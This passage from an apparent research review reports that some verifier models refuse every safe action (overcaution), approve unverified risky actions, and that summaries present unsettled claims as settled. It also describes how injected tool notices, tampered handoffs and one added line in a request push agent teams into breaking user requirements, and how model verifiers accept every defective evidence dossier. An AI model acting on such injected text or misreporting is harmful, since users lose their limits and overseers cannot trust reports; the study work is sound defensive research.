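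### The complete chain

Hu then ran the steps in sequence. A proposer made the marked claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised it, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for memory, and a third model decided. This summariser had lost the status most often in the audit, so the result is closer to a bad case than an average one.

| Verifier | Risky actions approved, mark intact | Risky actions approved, after the chain | Safe actions rejected, mark intact | Safe actions rejected, after the chain |
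|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The loss of the "unverified" status explains only part of the increase. The chain removed the status from 15 of the 40 risky notes. The other 25 kept it in some form, but Hu's averages imply that Llama still approved about 79% of them and that the two Qwen verifiers approved about 63% and 50%.

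Of the 15 notes without a status, 11 had also lost the claim of authorisation, so only four match the definition exactly by keeping the claim but dropping its status. Llama approved about 80% of the 11 notes without a claim, but only 24% of the original requests without one. As Hu acknowledges, the chain also changes the length and tone of the text, and a short, confident instruction may be easier to approve. The pipeline shows that the whole process is unsafe with these models, but the controlled comparison gives better evidence about the mark itself.

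### Why a more faithful summary did not help much

A better summariser did not fix the problem. When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B and left the rest of the chain alone, the status wording survived in 98% of cases, up from 59%. But risky approval fell only from 58% to 48% with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, and from 53% to 43% with Qwen2.5-14B. It had been at most 4% with the original mark intact. The intervals for the two summarisers overlap, so even the ten-point drop is uncertain.

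Hu attributes this to the position of the caveat. The original note described the authorisation as a claim by the planner that nobody had verified. A typical rewritten note states that the action "is authorized and within policy" and then adds "Verification not available". It is no longer clear what lacks verification, and a reader could think that an approval exists and only its paperwork is missing. A program that searched for the caveat would count it as preserved, even though the note now presents the authorisation as fact.

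A small test supports this explanation. Hu restored the same tag to notes that had lost their status, placing it either at the end or directly beside the claim. All three verifiers approved less often when the tag was beside the claim: 58% instead of 63% for Llama, 57% instead of 99% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 25% instead of 45% for Qwen2.5-14B. Only four notes per verifier still contained a claim to attach the tag to, so the sizes of these differences mean little.

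The position of the caveat in the summary is probably only part of the explanation. In a separate test, verifiers read Llama's summaries without a memory step, and approval rose by only 6 points. The memory step may have damaged summaries that were adequate when first written.

### Caution without discernment

With the mark intact, Qwen2.5-14B approved none of the risky actions, but it also refused every safe one. The detection and false rejection rates described earlier make the comparison easier. The risky actions can serve as canaries and the safe ones as controls, although they are not matched pairs. We can then subtract the rejection rate for safe actions from the rate for risky ones.

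| Verifier | Difference with the mark intact | Difference after the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 points | 19 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 points | 33 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 points | 43 points |
| Average | 29 points | 32 points |

On average, the verifiers distinguished risky from safe actions about equally well with and without the mark, but the mark made them refuse more actions of both kinds. It also helped Llama and Qwen2.5-7B tell the two apart, while Qwen2.5-14B lost all ability to do so.

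The mark means that nobody has verified the authorisation, whether the request is for a payment or a calendar entry. That is a good reason to hold back the payment but a poor reason to hold back the calendar entry. To treat them differently, the verifier has to judge from the request how much depends on authorisation. A verifier that has only learned to refuse when the word "unverified" appears will refuse both.

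### Remedies in the text

The simplest remedy is to tell the verifier that only verified authorisation counts. Hu tried this with six open-weight models. The effect of losing the mark disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it grew for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama began to refuse many safe requests whose authorisation carried the "verified" mark, so it was not following the rule either. Even a verifier that follows the rule perfectly will refuse a genuine approval if the summariser drops the word "verified". This is safer than accepting an unverified approval, but somebody then has to deal with the refusals.

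Asking the summariser to preserve the source and status of each claim removed nearly all of the effect for Llama and Mistral, and part of it for the Qwen models.

Adding the tag back afterwards lowered approval, but not to its original level. On the 15 notes that had lost their status, a tag at the end reduced Llama's approval from 85% to 69%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 73% to 55% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 68% to 41%. With the original mark, approval of the same actions had been between 0% and 8%. The repair also requires a reliable record of the claim's status, and a system with such a record could give it to the verifier directly.

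A more explicit warning reduced risky approval to zero for all three models in the wording test. Given how these models reacted to "unverified", it would be unwise to use such a warning without first measuring how many safe actions it makes them refuse.

### Carrying the status as a field

Putting a status in its own field offers little protection if a model has to copy the field, although software usually stores statuses this way and Hu recommends it for authorisation. Hu wrote the same information as ordinary prose, as a JSON field and in bracketed tags, and passed each version through one summariser. Two models then judged whether the claim was still marked as unverified.

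| Summariser | Prose | JSON field | Bracketed tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 10% | 23% to 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% to 25% | 85% to 88% | 35% to 42% |

On this test, JSON was the best format when Qwen wrote the summaries and the worst when Llama did. An operator who switched from prose to JSON because it worked with Qwen would lose nine out of ten statuses with Llama.

Claims kept their meaning more often in one study when agents had to return a structured record. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that lacked sufficient evidence through five agents. The agents exchanged either plain text or a JSON record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history. When one model filled all five positions, 63% of the final claims in plain text still meant the same as the original, compared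 with 97% in the records. With five different models, the figures were 31% and 96%.

The models were less reliable at copying the supporting information. When every stage used the same model, 84% to 94% of outputs at each stage kept all of it. In the mixed chain, the share fell to 65% at the fourth stage, where Mistral ran, and rose to almost 100% at the fifth. The fifth agent did not restore what Mistral had lost. Its score was high because each agent's output is compared only with the information that agent received. The scores for the single-model chains are consistent with anywhere from 52% to 84% of records passing at all five stages. Cao and Dou measured whether the information survived, but not whether it helped a receiver make better decisions.

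It would be safer to keep a claim's verification status where the models can't change it. A program can store the status under the claim's identifier when somebody verifies the claim, and the tool gateway can look it up before carrying out the action. The agents can then summarise freely, because rewording a claim doesn't change its stored status. A signature can protect this record against later changes, as it can protect the requirements of a task. Hu did not build such a system. Summaries that merge several claims would be difficult to handle, because the program would need to know which claims the new sentence rests on and should give it the weakest status among them.

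### What current models might do

Most of the verifiers in Hu's study are small models from 2024, and there appears to be no replication of the approval test on frontier models. There is no reason to expect size alone to fix the problem. Among the Qwen models, the two largest were the most sensitive to the "unverified" mark, so removing it affected them most. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest model in the study, approved 99% of the risky actions on a bare claim. When Hu asked them directly, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could usually tell whether a note had lost its status, but this doesn't show whether they would notice while deciding on a refund.

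*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how frontier models summarise. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, compressed the history of half-finished tasks to a tenth of its length, and another agent continued from each summary. That agent had solved all 200 tasks three times out of three without compression, but working from the summaries it succeeded only 57% of the time on average, and 69% with the best summariser.

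In 57% of the runs that failed early, and 46% of those that ran out of permitted actions, the summary presented an open hypothesis as settled. This is the same kind of loss, but it affects a research finding rather than an authorisation. The percentages cover only failed runs, so they do not show how common the error is in summaries generally. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the twelve models under test, did the labelling, and people reviewed only a subset. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a related loss in frontier models' first summaries, which dropped about one of three task rules on average.

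In one task that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent had to find a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school under a Latin name. The agent had found Emmanuel College, which fitted some clues but has a Hebrew name. GLM 5.3 Flash headed its summary "Answer Identified", and the next agent submitted the wrong school after two actions. Summaries that recorded the doubt led to longer searches, most of which ended at a different wrong school.

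A summary can also make a rejected candidate seem possible again. In another task, the agent had ruled out an article because it had eight authors when the question required seven. All twelve summaries kept that fact. Three also said that the agent had rejected the article, and one listed the discrepancy without suggesting another check. All four led to the right answer. The other eight described the article as still possible. Three of those led to the right answer after 22 to 36 actions. With the other five, the next agent used up all 39 permitted actions on a question that the first agent had already settled.

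## Task requirements changed during a handoff

An agent that divides a job among other agents must also pass on the user's requirements. If a requirement changes along the way, every later agent can do its work correctly and still violate what the user asked for. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a team of agents breaks its user's requirements, and how well a signed list of those requirements prevents this, in *Signed but Not Safe*. They fixed their main hypotheses and analysis before the first model call and disclosed what they added later.

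### The tasks and the agents

Each task is an invented business request about IT access, a payment approval or a new vendor. The team has to choose values for three settings. Each request contains two mandatory requirements, some preferences, six sentences of background and an old draft rule described as withdrawn.

Only the orchestrator reads the request. It writes a handoff for two workers, which propose values for their own settings, and for a merger, which turns the proposals into a final decision. The attacks target one of the two requirements. This requirement always concerns settings of both workers, so neither worker can satisfy it alone. It also conflicts with the preferences, so a team that loses the requirement and follows the preferences will violate it.

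A run counts as a violation if the team commits to a decision that breaks at least one of the original requirements, and as a success if the decision meets them all. If the team refuses to act, the run counts as neither, so Chen and colleagues report both figures.

The teams worked under five conditions:

- No interference.
- Relay: a model shortens the handoff to at most 120 words.
- Tampering: a program rewrites the target requirement in transit.
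- Notice to a worker: a tool's output claims that the user has revised the target.
- Notice to the merger: a tool's output claims that the target is only advisory.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks, with six ways of passing on and checking the requirements, for a total of 1,440 runs. Smaller versions of the experiment used gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, with 432 runs each, and GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, with 108 runs. The study included no flagship model.

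### From a request to a signed list

The signed arrangement works as follows:

1. The orchestrator copies each requirement from the request word for word. Beside it, the orchestrator writes a rule that a program can evaluate, for example that three settings add up to at most 3.
2. A program drops any item whose quotation does not occur in the request or whose rule does not follow the permitted grammar.
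3. The program adds the task's identifier and a nonce, puts the list into a standard format and signs it. No model ever sees the key.
4. When the list arrives, a program checks the signature. If the check fails, the run ends before any worker starts.
5. The workers make their proposals and the merger decides.
6. A program evaluates every rule on the decision. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets a single chance to correct it. If the new decision also breaks a rule, the team refuses to act.

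The runs used one secret key for both signing and checking, so a signature could not show which agent had signed. Chen and colleagues later re-signed the 832 stored lists with separate public and private keys, and every verdict stayed the same.

### A limit changed from 3 to 5

In one group of tasks, the levels of three settings must add up to no more than 3, and the tampering program raises this limit to 5. Suppose each setting can take levels 0 to 2, the team prefers high levels, and the merger chooses 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5.

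| List that arrives | What the program does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original, limit 3 | Finds that 5 is more than 3 | The merger has to correct its decision |
| Altered, limit 5, no signature | Finds that 5 is not more than 5 | The team commits to a violation |
| Altered, limit 5, old signature | Finds that the signature does not match the list | The team refuses before any worker starts |

In the unsigned case, the program works correctly but has only the forged limit. The tampering also replaces the quotation, so the quoted sentence agrees with the rule. A user who wanted a limit of 5 would have produced the same list, so only the signature, which the attacker cannot forge, distinguishes the forged list from a genuine one.

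With Qwen3-8B, tampering led to violations in 38 of 48 runs with an unsigned list and in none with a signed list. Chen and colleagues treat the second result as a sanity check, since a signature detects any changed byte by design. No run with a signed list succeeded under tampering either. The program can detect that the list was changed but cannot recover the original, so an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work.

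### One mechanism at a time

These are the numbers of violations with Qwen3-8B, out of 48 runs each. The last column gives the successes when nobody interfered.

| Arrangement | No interference | Relay | Tampering | Notice to worker | Notice to merger | Successes, no interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 30 | 36 | 44 | 36 | 29 | 18 |
| JSON list, no check | 27 | 27 | 44 | 31 | 25 | 21 |
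| JSON list, model checks | 9 | 8 | 25 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Unsigned list of rules, program checks | 7 | 7 | 38 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| Signed list of rules, program checks | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| Perfect signed list, program checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

**Explicit list versus free text.** Putting the requirements in a JSON list made little difference unless something also checked the decision. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary compression kept only 17% of users' side constraints, while a separate list kept over 90%. The two results are compatible because the paper measured whether a constraint survives, and a merger can read a constraint and still break it.

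Replacing the JSON list with rules that a program checks reduced violations from 27 to 7 when nobody interfered. This changed both the form of the requirements and the checking, but a model that checked the plain JSON list reduced violations to 9, so most of the gain probably comes from having any check. The team did not make better decisions. With the unsigned list, 31 of its 48 first decisions broke a requirement, and the program turned most of these into refusals. Over the first two conditions, the success rate was only 1.0 percentage point higher than with the JSON list (95% interval −16.7 to 18.8).

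**Signed versus unsigned lists.** When the list was tampered with, signing it reduced violations by 79.2 points (66.7 to 89.6) with Qwen3-8B, by 50.0 (33.3 to 66.7) with gpt-oss-20b and by 91.7 (80.6 to 100) with gemma-4-12b. Signing made no difference when a false notice misled the worker or the merger, because the list itself was intact. Rewording a signed list makes it invalid, but the relay had instructions to keep the format, and it caused the program to reject only 2.1% of signed lists.

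A model checker, as well as the program, judged the first decision in every run that had a signed list. It saw the same list and decision as the program, but its judgments did not affect the outcome. After false notices, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The program caught 48 of them and the model caught 36, a difference of 19.7 percentage points (6.7 to 34.4). On 28 sound decisions from runs without an attack, the program's false rejection rate was 42.9 points lower than the model's (14.3 to 71.4).

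The program evaluates its rules exactly, so all 13 of its misses come from faulty lists. The model had one fixed prompt. A stronger checker might narrow the gap, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. The other two main models made only 4 and 11 such wrong decisions, too few for a useful comparison.

**Extracted list against a perfect one.** In the last arrangement, the researchers supplied the correct rules instead of having the orchestrator extract them. Violations fell to zero, an average of 11.2 points (4.6 to 19.6) below the ordinary signed list. This was nearly inevitable, because an exact check of the right rules cannot pass a wrong decision, so the difference measures how many violations come from extraction. Even with perfect rules, the team refused 19 of the 48 requests when nobody interfered, because Qwen3-8B could not find a valid decision in two attempts.

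### The 20.1-point difference

Over the three attacks combined, the violation rate was 9.0% for the signed arrangement, 29.2% for the arrangement with a model checker, and 69.4% for the unchecked JSON list. The signed arrangement's rate was 60.4 points lower than the JSON list's (51.4 to 69.4) and 20.1 points lower than the model checker arrangement's (11.1 to 29.9).

Most of the signed arrangement's 20.1-point advantage over the model checker came from the signature rather than the program. The signed arrangement had 29 fewer violations, and tampering accounted for 25 of that difference, because the signature stopped those runs before the program had any decision to check. For the two kinds of false notice together, the model checker had 17 violations and the signed arrangement had 13. Without the signature, the program did worse than the model checker, with 51 violations under attack compared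 with 42. The 19.7 points measured on identical decisions are therefore a better estimate of what the program adds.

With gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, the advantage over the model checker was larger, at 36.1 and 40.3 points, but it again came from the runs with tampering. Without tampering, the signed list had slightly more violations than an unchecked JSON list: 4 versus 1 in 36 runs for gpt-oss-20b, and 6 versus 3 for gemma-4-12b. These models nearly always obeyed the plain list, so the program had few mistakes to catch, while extraction introduced new ones. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) also found a large difference between models without an attack, with the division of a task among agents weakening or losing 56% to 85% of the relevant policy facts with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 3% to 6% with gpt-4.1-mini.

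The model checker also used 1.51 times as many tokens as the plain JSON list, compared with 1.25 times for the signed arrangement. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap for whole messages. Its program sends each message by several routes and accepts the version that most routes agree on, which needs no extra model calls. A model judge used 35 times as many tokens. It also blocked up to 44.2% of sound outputs in one agent framework, though none in another. Agreement between routes shows only that the message arrived as the sender wrote it.

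### Requirements extracted wrongly

The program signs whatever list the orchestrator gives it, so if the list contains a wrong rule, the program signs that rule and later enforces it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out a similar limit in one payment protocol, where the signatures cover the transaction but not the decision behind it.

When nobody interfered, Qwen3-8B extracted 149 items, and the filter dropped 10 of them. Three had quotations that did not occur in the request, and seven had invalid rules. Of the remaining 139 items, 54 were preferences that the orchestrator had listed as mandatory. Their quotations were genuine, so the filter did not drop them.

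In one of the requests, such an item can block a reasonable decision. An administrator grant requires a security review, and a security review rules out the vendor's VPN access. The team would also prefer to make the grant and skip the review. If the orchestrator lists both preferences as mandatory, no decision can satisfy the list, because the grant requires the review. The team then refuses, although it could have made the grant with a review and without the VPN access.

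A wrong rule can also let a violation through. Suppose the orchestrator correctly copies the sentence that a decision with a security review cannot include VPN access, but reverses the rule, so that a decision without VPN access must include a review. A decision with both a review and VPN access would pass, although it violates the copied sentence.

Verbatim quotation is necessary because it stops a model from adding requirements that appear nowhere in the request. But it does not show that the sentence is an obligation, that the rule means the same as the sentence, or that the list is complete. The filter can make a list less complete. If one of the seven invalid rules belonged to a real requirement, the program signed the list without it. With gpt-oss-20b, the filter removed every item in 5 of 36 tasks, and the team could not continue.

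*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on correct entries in a test of privacy. The handoff listed who was allowed to see each fact. With a correct list, neither of the two main models leaked anything in 48 outputs. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the models leaked in 11 and 15 outputs. When the researchers reversed the permissions, the models leaked in 44 and 38, about as many as without any restrictions. The format was the same throughout, so the protection came from the content of the list.

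### An attack before the signature

Chen and colleagues then attacked the extraction by adding one line to the text the orchestrator reads. Depending on the task, they used the line to withdraw the target requirement, rewrite it or tell the orchestrator to leave it out.

| Model | Violations with a signed list, no interference | Violations with the added line | Increase in points, with 95% interval |
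|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 22.9 (12.5 to 35.4) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 52.8 (30.6 to 72.2) |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 80.6 (66.7 to 91.7) |

In each of these violations, the list was already wrong when the program signed it. The quotation filter could not catch the error because it compares each quotation with the text that the orchestrator received, and that text included the attacker's line.

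### Checking the list before signing it

For high-stakes use, Chen and colleagues propose that the user confirm the extracted list before the program signs it, or that a second extraction produce another list for item-by-item comparison. They also recommend extracting requirements only from text that demonstrably comes from the user. They did not test confirmation or a second extraction.

A user who has to confirm a list needs to understand its rules, not just recognise the quotations. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a method that could help. A translator sees only the formal rule and puts it into ordinary language, and the system then compares this description with the original requirement. This comparison would probably reveal the reversed VPN rule.

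A second extraction might send many requests to a person, because it may often disagree with the first. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini turn the numerical criteria of 96 clinical trials into formal rules twice, and the two versions agreed for only 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. Maji used one prompt for the literal wording and another for the clinical intent, which probably explains some of the disagreement. A pair of newer models agreed on 34.4%.

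Agreement is also weak evidence if the two extractions are not independent. In an earlier version of Maji's test, both agents received the same list of facts, and they agreed at the first attempt on 50 of 52 documents. Two extractions from a request that contains an attacker's line could likewise agree on the attacker's version. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, over 99% soundness from comparing repeated formalisations. High soundness means that the system rarely accepts a wrong statement, but it may still reject many correct ones.

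Chen and colleagues wrote a program that does part of the work. It refuses to sign if a sentence with a word such as "must" or "never" has no valid item in the list. It also rejects items whose quotation contains no such word, which catches many preferences. On the recorded runs, it stopped every violation that followed the added line, but it refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b.

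The refusal percentages overstate how many successes were lost. Of the 22 ordinary requests that the program refused with Qwen3-8B, only 4 would have succeeded, while 7 would have ended in a violation and 11 had already ended without a decision. The program's perfect record against the added line should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers took some of its word lists from the attacks. The program would miss an attack that kept the original sentence but attached a different rule within the permitted values.

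Another option is to check each high-impact tool call against the original request before the agent makes it. *MasDrift* (2026) found that this preserved the user's limits with little reduction in the number of completed tasks. The check does not depend on a list that may have changed during handoffs. However, the checker still has to interpret the request correctly, and it would also read any text an attacker had put in the request.

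## EvidenceNet: network evidence with planted defects

A router is a device that passes data between computer networks, and a route is an entry in its memory that gives the next stop for data going to a particular destination. Routers send each other their routes, so the effect of a change on one router often depends on the settings of its neighbours. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies agents that each control one router and have to make a joint change.

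Restricting each agent to one router limits the damage it can do, but then no agent can see whether the whole change worked. For example, router 1 may accept a command to announce a new route that never reaches router 3. If the failed change is marked complete, the operator may move traffic to the new path or remove the old one. EvidenceNet is a software layer that decides whether a change is complete. The agents plan the change, configure the routers and interpret the output, but they cannot make that decision.

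### What counts as evidence

Each task has a *completion contract*, a list of observations that together would establish that the change worked. For each observation, the contract specifies the router to query, the exact command, a program rule that decides whether the output is satisfactory, and how recent the output must be. If two routers should be neighbours, the contract needs two observations, because each router must list the other. The contract can also require two observations to agree, for example that a route has the same label at both routers.

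A change then goes through these steps:

1. A coordinator agent divides the task, and the agent for each router proposes commands.
2. A program called a wrapper forwards a command only if it concerns that agent's own router. It also refuses commands that change settings but pose as queries.
3. After the change, another program requests every observation in the contract, and the wrapper for the right router runs the query.
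4. The evidence broker, also a program, turns each output into a record. The records together form a dossier.
5. A model verifier reads the dossier and the operator's request. It says which observations the evidence supports and whether to accept the change.
6. A gate applies the acceptance formula, and applies it again immediately before submission.

The broker fills in the record itself, and no text from an agent can create or alter one.

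| Fields in the record | What the gate can check with them |
|---|---|
| Record identity, request identifier, requester, collector | The record answers this request |
| Source router, command, item in the contract | The right query ran on the right router |
| Execution status, full output, hash of the output | The query ran, and nobody has changed its output |
| Collection time, network version | No later command has made the record out of date |

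The network version is a single counter for the whole network, which Zhang and colleagues call the global epoch. Every successful configuration command raises it, and any observation with an earlier number is stale. If the broker has collected ten observations and another command then succeeds, the broker has to collect all ten again, even if the command was unrelated to them.

This is wasteful, but it avoids working out which observations a command might affect. The counter misses any change that bypasses the wrappers. The broker also collects observations one after another, following a fixed wait that may be too short for the routers to settle. This can matter because some routine changes briefly disturb the network. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) describes a sequence of commands that is harmless the first time an agent runs it. When the agent repeats it, one command silences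 every connection before the next restores the one that matters, and two routers may lose contact in between.

### The acceptance formula

Write *D* for the dossier and *e*ₒ for the record of a required observation *o*. In slightly simplified notation, EvidenceNet accepts the change if

*C*(*D*) ∧ *X*(*D*) ∧ *V*(*D*) ∧ ⋀ₒ [*B*(*e*ₒ) ∧ *F*(*e*ₒ) ∧ *Q*(*e*ₒ) ∧ *S*(*e*ₒ)]

where the large ∧ means that everything in the square brackets must hold for every required observation.

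| Term | What it requires | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Every required observation has a usable record, and the model's answer covers each one exactly once | Program |
| *X* | Records that the contract requires to agree do agree | Program |
| *B* | The record matches its request, router, command and hash | Program |
| *F* | The record is from the current network version | Program |
| *Q* | The output meets the success condition in the contract | Program |
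| *S* | The record supports the required observation | Model |
| *V* | The dossier as a whole justifies acceptance | Model |

Of the four conditions for accepting a result, *B* covers integrity and attribution, and *F* covers freshness. The fourth, scope, depends on whoever wrote the contract, because *C* only checks that nothing on the contract's list is missing. *Q* goes beyond these conditions by testing whether the result is good as well as genuine.

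Because "and" joins all the terms, EvidenceNet accepts a dossier only if it passes every deterministic check and the model answers yes. Adding the model can therefore reduce the number of accepted dossiers but not increase it. The model is useful if the dossiers it removes are mostly faulty. If it always answers yes, the gate accepts the same dossiers as it would without a model.

After a refusal, EvidenceNet allows one round of repair, in which agents see the failed observations and propose corrections. Zhang and colleagues planted a fault on one router in each of 18 runs. The network recovered in all nine runs that allowed a repair and in none of the other nine. In each repair, the agents sent commands to all three routers, although only one was known to need it. Each command raised the counter, so the broker had to collect a complete new dossier.

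### Forty-five replayed changes

Zhang and colleagues built their prototype on NetAgentBench, which runs real routing software in containers and scores an agent by the final state of the network. They recorded the commands from 45 agent runs, 15 for each of three tasks: connecting two routers as neighbours, passing a route along a chain of routers, and filtering out certain routes. They replayed the commands on fresh copies of the network. NetAgentBench's evaluator, which neither the agents nor the gate had access to, found that 32 of the resulting networks met every requirement and 13 did not.

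EvidenceNet accepted all 32 sound runs and rejected all 13 defective ones. If the 45 runs were independent, its detection rate would be at least 79% and its false rejection rate at most 9%, each with 95% confidence. The runs cover only three tasks, so the true limits are looser. The researchers wrote both the contracts and the hidden checks for these tasks, so the agreement between them is little evidence of how complete an operator's own contract would be.

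A baseline that saw only the record of executed commands caught every failure, but only by rejecting all 45. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the baseline received no observations from after the change, so the comparison measures the value of looking at the network afterwards. It does not test the bindings in the evidence records.

### Evidence from the wrong router or the wrong time

The second experiment tests the bindings. Zhang and colleagues took one successful run from each task and replayed it three times under each of five conditions, which gives nine dossiers per condition. They compared EvidenceNet with a content-only check, which ignores where and when an observation was made, and with the gate run without its model verifier.

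| Evidence in the dossier | Does the network work? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by the gate without a model | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Another record substituted | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

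The content-only check accepted all 27 dossiers with wrong-source, substituted or stale evidence, and the deterministic gate rejected all 27. The model verifier changed no decisions. The last two rows differ only in when the broker collected the evidence. Once the broker queried the routers again, even the content-only check rejected all nine dossiers, so the fault was easy to see in current output.

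The network worked in 18 of the 27 cases, however, so accepting the dossier would have approved a broken network only in the nine stale cases. The other 18 refusals are false rejections as Zhang and colleagues define them, because the gate refused changes that the evaluator found successful. The gate was still right to refuse, because the evidence in those dossiers could not establish that the network worked. If router 1 supplies the output that should have come from router 3, we can't tell whether the route reached router 3. Repeating a query is usually easy, so refusing does little harm here.

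The experiment also has a narrow base, because all the dossiers come from three original runs and repeating a deterministic check adds almost no information. The substituted records were genuine records from an honest broker, used in the wrong place. A compromised router that reported a plausible but false state would pass all the checks on origin and freshness.

### Twenty-four defects in plain view

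The deterministic checks had left the model verifier nothing to do, so the third experiment used defects that those checks do not cover. Zhang and colleagues took six sound dossiers, each from a different successful task, and made four altered versions of each. Every altered version had one defect that a reader could see in the dossier:

- It contained an outdated snapshot, which is staleness.
- It attributed output to a command that the contract does not list. This is closest to out-of-scope reuse, because the contract never accepted that command as evidence.
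- A later observation contradicted an earlier one on which the dossier still relied, which is also staleness.
- It presented a summary from a monitoring system as raw output from the router, which is misattribution.

The gate checks freshness and commands by reading the fields of the record. The altered dossiers passed the gate, so the defects were presumably outside those fields.

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged all 30 dossiers three times. The researchers hid the labels, gave the dossiers neutral names, shuffled them and used a separate session for every call. Both models accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. A rule-based checker, which the researchers had fixed beforehand and hidden from the models, accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 altered ones.

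Both models therefore had detection and false rejection rates of 0%, so their verdicts did not distinguish sound dossiers from altered ones. A program that always printed "accept" would have given the same verdicts on every repetition, so the models' consistency and their agreement with each other are not evidence of accuracy.

### How high the true rate could be

A verifier that catches none of 24 defects might still catch some in a larger test. The usual formula for a standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), misses this uncertainty because it gives zero when the observed rate *p* is zero. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) covers this kind of error. The exact limit used earlier for ten missed canaries is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) for *n* independent cases, so the limit depends on how many cases count as independent.

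| What counts as one case | *n* | Upper limit on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each verdict by one model | 72 | 4% |
| Each altered dossier | 24 | 12% |
| Each original dossier | 6 | 39% |

The 4% limit is unjustified because three verdicts on one dossier are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this for repeated answers to one question. Choosing between 12% and 39% is harder because the four altered versions of a dossier share the same network, task and nearly all of their text. If a model's verdict depends entirely on what the versions share, the four count as one case, the sample size is six, and the limit is 39%. If the verdict depends only on the defect and chance, 24 is a fair count, and the limit is 12%. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same dossier, the 24 count as about ten cases, and the limit is 27%.

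The data cannot settle this, because Miller's method for related questions estimates the correlation from variation in the scores, and these scores did not vary. An operator should probably plan with the limit of 39%, and a verifier that caught that share of defects would still miss about three in five. The same limit applies to any single kind of defect, since there were six examples of each.

### Whether the comparison was fair

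The rule-based checker's perfect score is weak evidence about rules in general. It succeeded because its makers already knew which four kinds of defect to look for and wrote it for exactly those. They point out that it recognises nothing else. The gate's ordinary rules missed all 24, as did both models.

The checker's score shows that a program could separate these dossiers from the sound ones, so missing information does not explain the models' errors.

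The models may not have known that the defects mattered. A monitoring summary that lists two routers as connected is some evidence that they are, so to reject it a model would need to know that the contract accepts only raw output. The altered dossiers were also versions of successful runs, so a model that judged only whether the change had probably worked had some reason to accept them. Zhang and colleagues did not try a prompt that listed what makes evidence unacceptable. Such a prompt might have produced a better score, since an instruction to check every step did so in Mohammadi's tests when all the steps were in view.

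### Whether larger models would do better

Both models are small. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 mini as a faster model for high-volume work and reports that it scores 60% on a benchmark of computer terminal tasks, compared with 75% for the full GPT-5.4. OpenAI suggests giving the mini version narrower jobs and leaving planning and "final judgment" to a larger model, but EvidenceNet used the mini version for final judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes the other model as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, tuned for speed, that does not run tests unless a user asks.

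Larger models can also accept too much. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge comments on students' programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship at the time, rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%), but also the largest share of valid ones (16.2%). A majority vote of all 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four models rejected it raised this to 30.9%. EvidenceNet's formula gives its verifier a similar power to block, which has no effect if the verifier never uses it.

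Other work suggests that newer, larger models can err in the opposite direction. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the full GPT-5.4 verified coding work strictly, often treating optional conditions as requirements. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same work overlapped by only 20.6%. Predicting one model's mistakes from another's would therefore be risky, even when their overall scores are similar.

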